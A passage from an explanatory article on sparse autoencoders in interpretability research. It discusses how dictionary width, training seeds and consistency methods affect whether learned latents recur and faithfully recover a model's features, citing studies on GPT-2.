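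Latents that lower the error are called novel because they contain information that the narrower SAE lacks. The others, called reconstruction latents, overlap with latents the narrower SAE already has. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified a GPT-2 latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the narrower SAE was below 0.7.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel compared with the SAE half its width. One of them was active on "make sure", and the narrower SAE had no similar latent. When this latent was active, error rose by 0.589 in the narrower SAE and by 0.293 in the wider one.

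When the researchers added a reconstruction latent to the narrower SAE, they removed the similar latents already there to avoid counting the same information twice. They could turn one SAE into the next size up by adding the novel latents and then making these swaps, and the error fell on average at both steps.

The novel latents show that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, but wide dictionaries can replace basic features with combinations of them. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". This is sparser, because only one latent is active at a time, but the latents no longer represent individual colours and shapes.

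Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Theirs had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

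The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, which supports the idea that wide dictionaries combine the units of narrower ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't prove that the network builds "Einstein" from these parts, because the network could have a separate Einstein feature whose direction lies close to those of related concepts.

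The evidence that narrow SAEs are incomplete is therefore stronger than the evidence that wide ones aren't atomic. From both lines of evidence, Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a canonical dictionary. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several widths and use the one that suits the task.

### What to expect from a dictionary

Paulo and Belrose reach a similar conclusion from their experiments with seeds. They think researchers should treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as a list of the features a model really uses. The best evidence for this view is that dictionaries agree less as they get wider, whereas we would expect them to agree more if they were converging on a fixed list.

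Song and colleagues argue that researchers should try to make dictionaries consistent and report how consistent they are. Even for those who judge a decomposition by its usefulness, they argue, stability makes it more useful, because descriptions of latents then carry over to the next run and other researchers can check them. In their tests, the descriptions of matched latents with very similar directions received an average similarity rating of 8.3 out of 10, compared with 1.7 for pairs with the least similar directions.

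Several methods do increase agreement:

- *Aligned Training (2026)* ties each latent's encoder row to its decoder direction.
- *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency (2025)* gives latents a fixed order and reports more agreement than with Matryoshka SAEs.
- *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* presents two designs that improve on TopK in both stability and reconstruction.

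Song and colleagues also use a theorem to argue that TopK SAEs can be fully consistent. If two dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly with $k$ active latents, and different sparse combinations never give the same activation, they must be identical up to the order and scale of their directions. But the theorem's guarantee relies on the data including a particular set of

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

combinations, where $m$ is the number of latents. For 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, that is about $10^{363}$. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't promise that, and real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly either.

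If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, some of the disagreement doesn't need fixing, because the subspace is stable and its basis is arbitrary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds? (2026)* supports this view with a theorem that if a concept occupies a subspace and an SAE reconstructs it well, the SAE's directions capture that subspace about as accurately as they reconstruct the concept. The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with a slower search and assumes that the decoder directions overlap very little. For a two-dimensional concept, every pair of directions must have a cosine similarity below 1/3, which is unlikely in dictionaries with many related latents.

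I think the evidence favours different views for different latents. On GPT-2, about half of the latents recur in nearly every run, so it makes sense to treat them as reproducible findings. A shared subspace is a plausible explanation for the 10% that almost never recur, but researchers can learn little from a subspace with hundreds of dimensions until someone finds smaller, meaningful parts of it. The pragmatic view fits best for very wide dictionaries, where even two runs share only a small fraction of their latents.

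### Agreement without faithfulness

A dictionary can be perfectly reproducible without being faithful. Principal component analysis gives essentially the same directions every time, but no more directions than the space has dimensions, so it can't recover features in superposition. An SAE that learned the nine coloured shapes on every run would also be consistent, but it would fail to recover the six basic features.

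The training objective can produce such errors in every run. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that sparse reconstruction can reward merging and splitting features even with unlimited data. The training procedure can also make runs agree. In one of Liu's experiments, resetting dead latents briefly raised the similarity between runs to 0.888, but the similarity then fell below its level without resetting.

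Low agreement between runs doesn't always mean that an SAE has missed the true features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 features. The dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other, because the spare latents differed between runs. They also warn that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness.

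Stability provides some information that descriptions of latents don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but many of the unstable ones still got high interpretability scores. The stable latents in the trained model must therefore reflect something GPT-2 learned in training. To find out whether GPT-2 uses them, researchers would still have to change them and measure the effect on its output, as Menon and colleagues did with the adjective latent, which had almost no effect.
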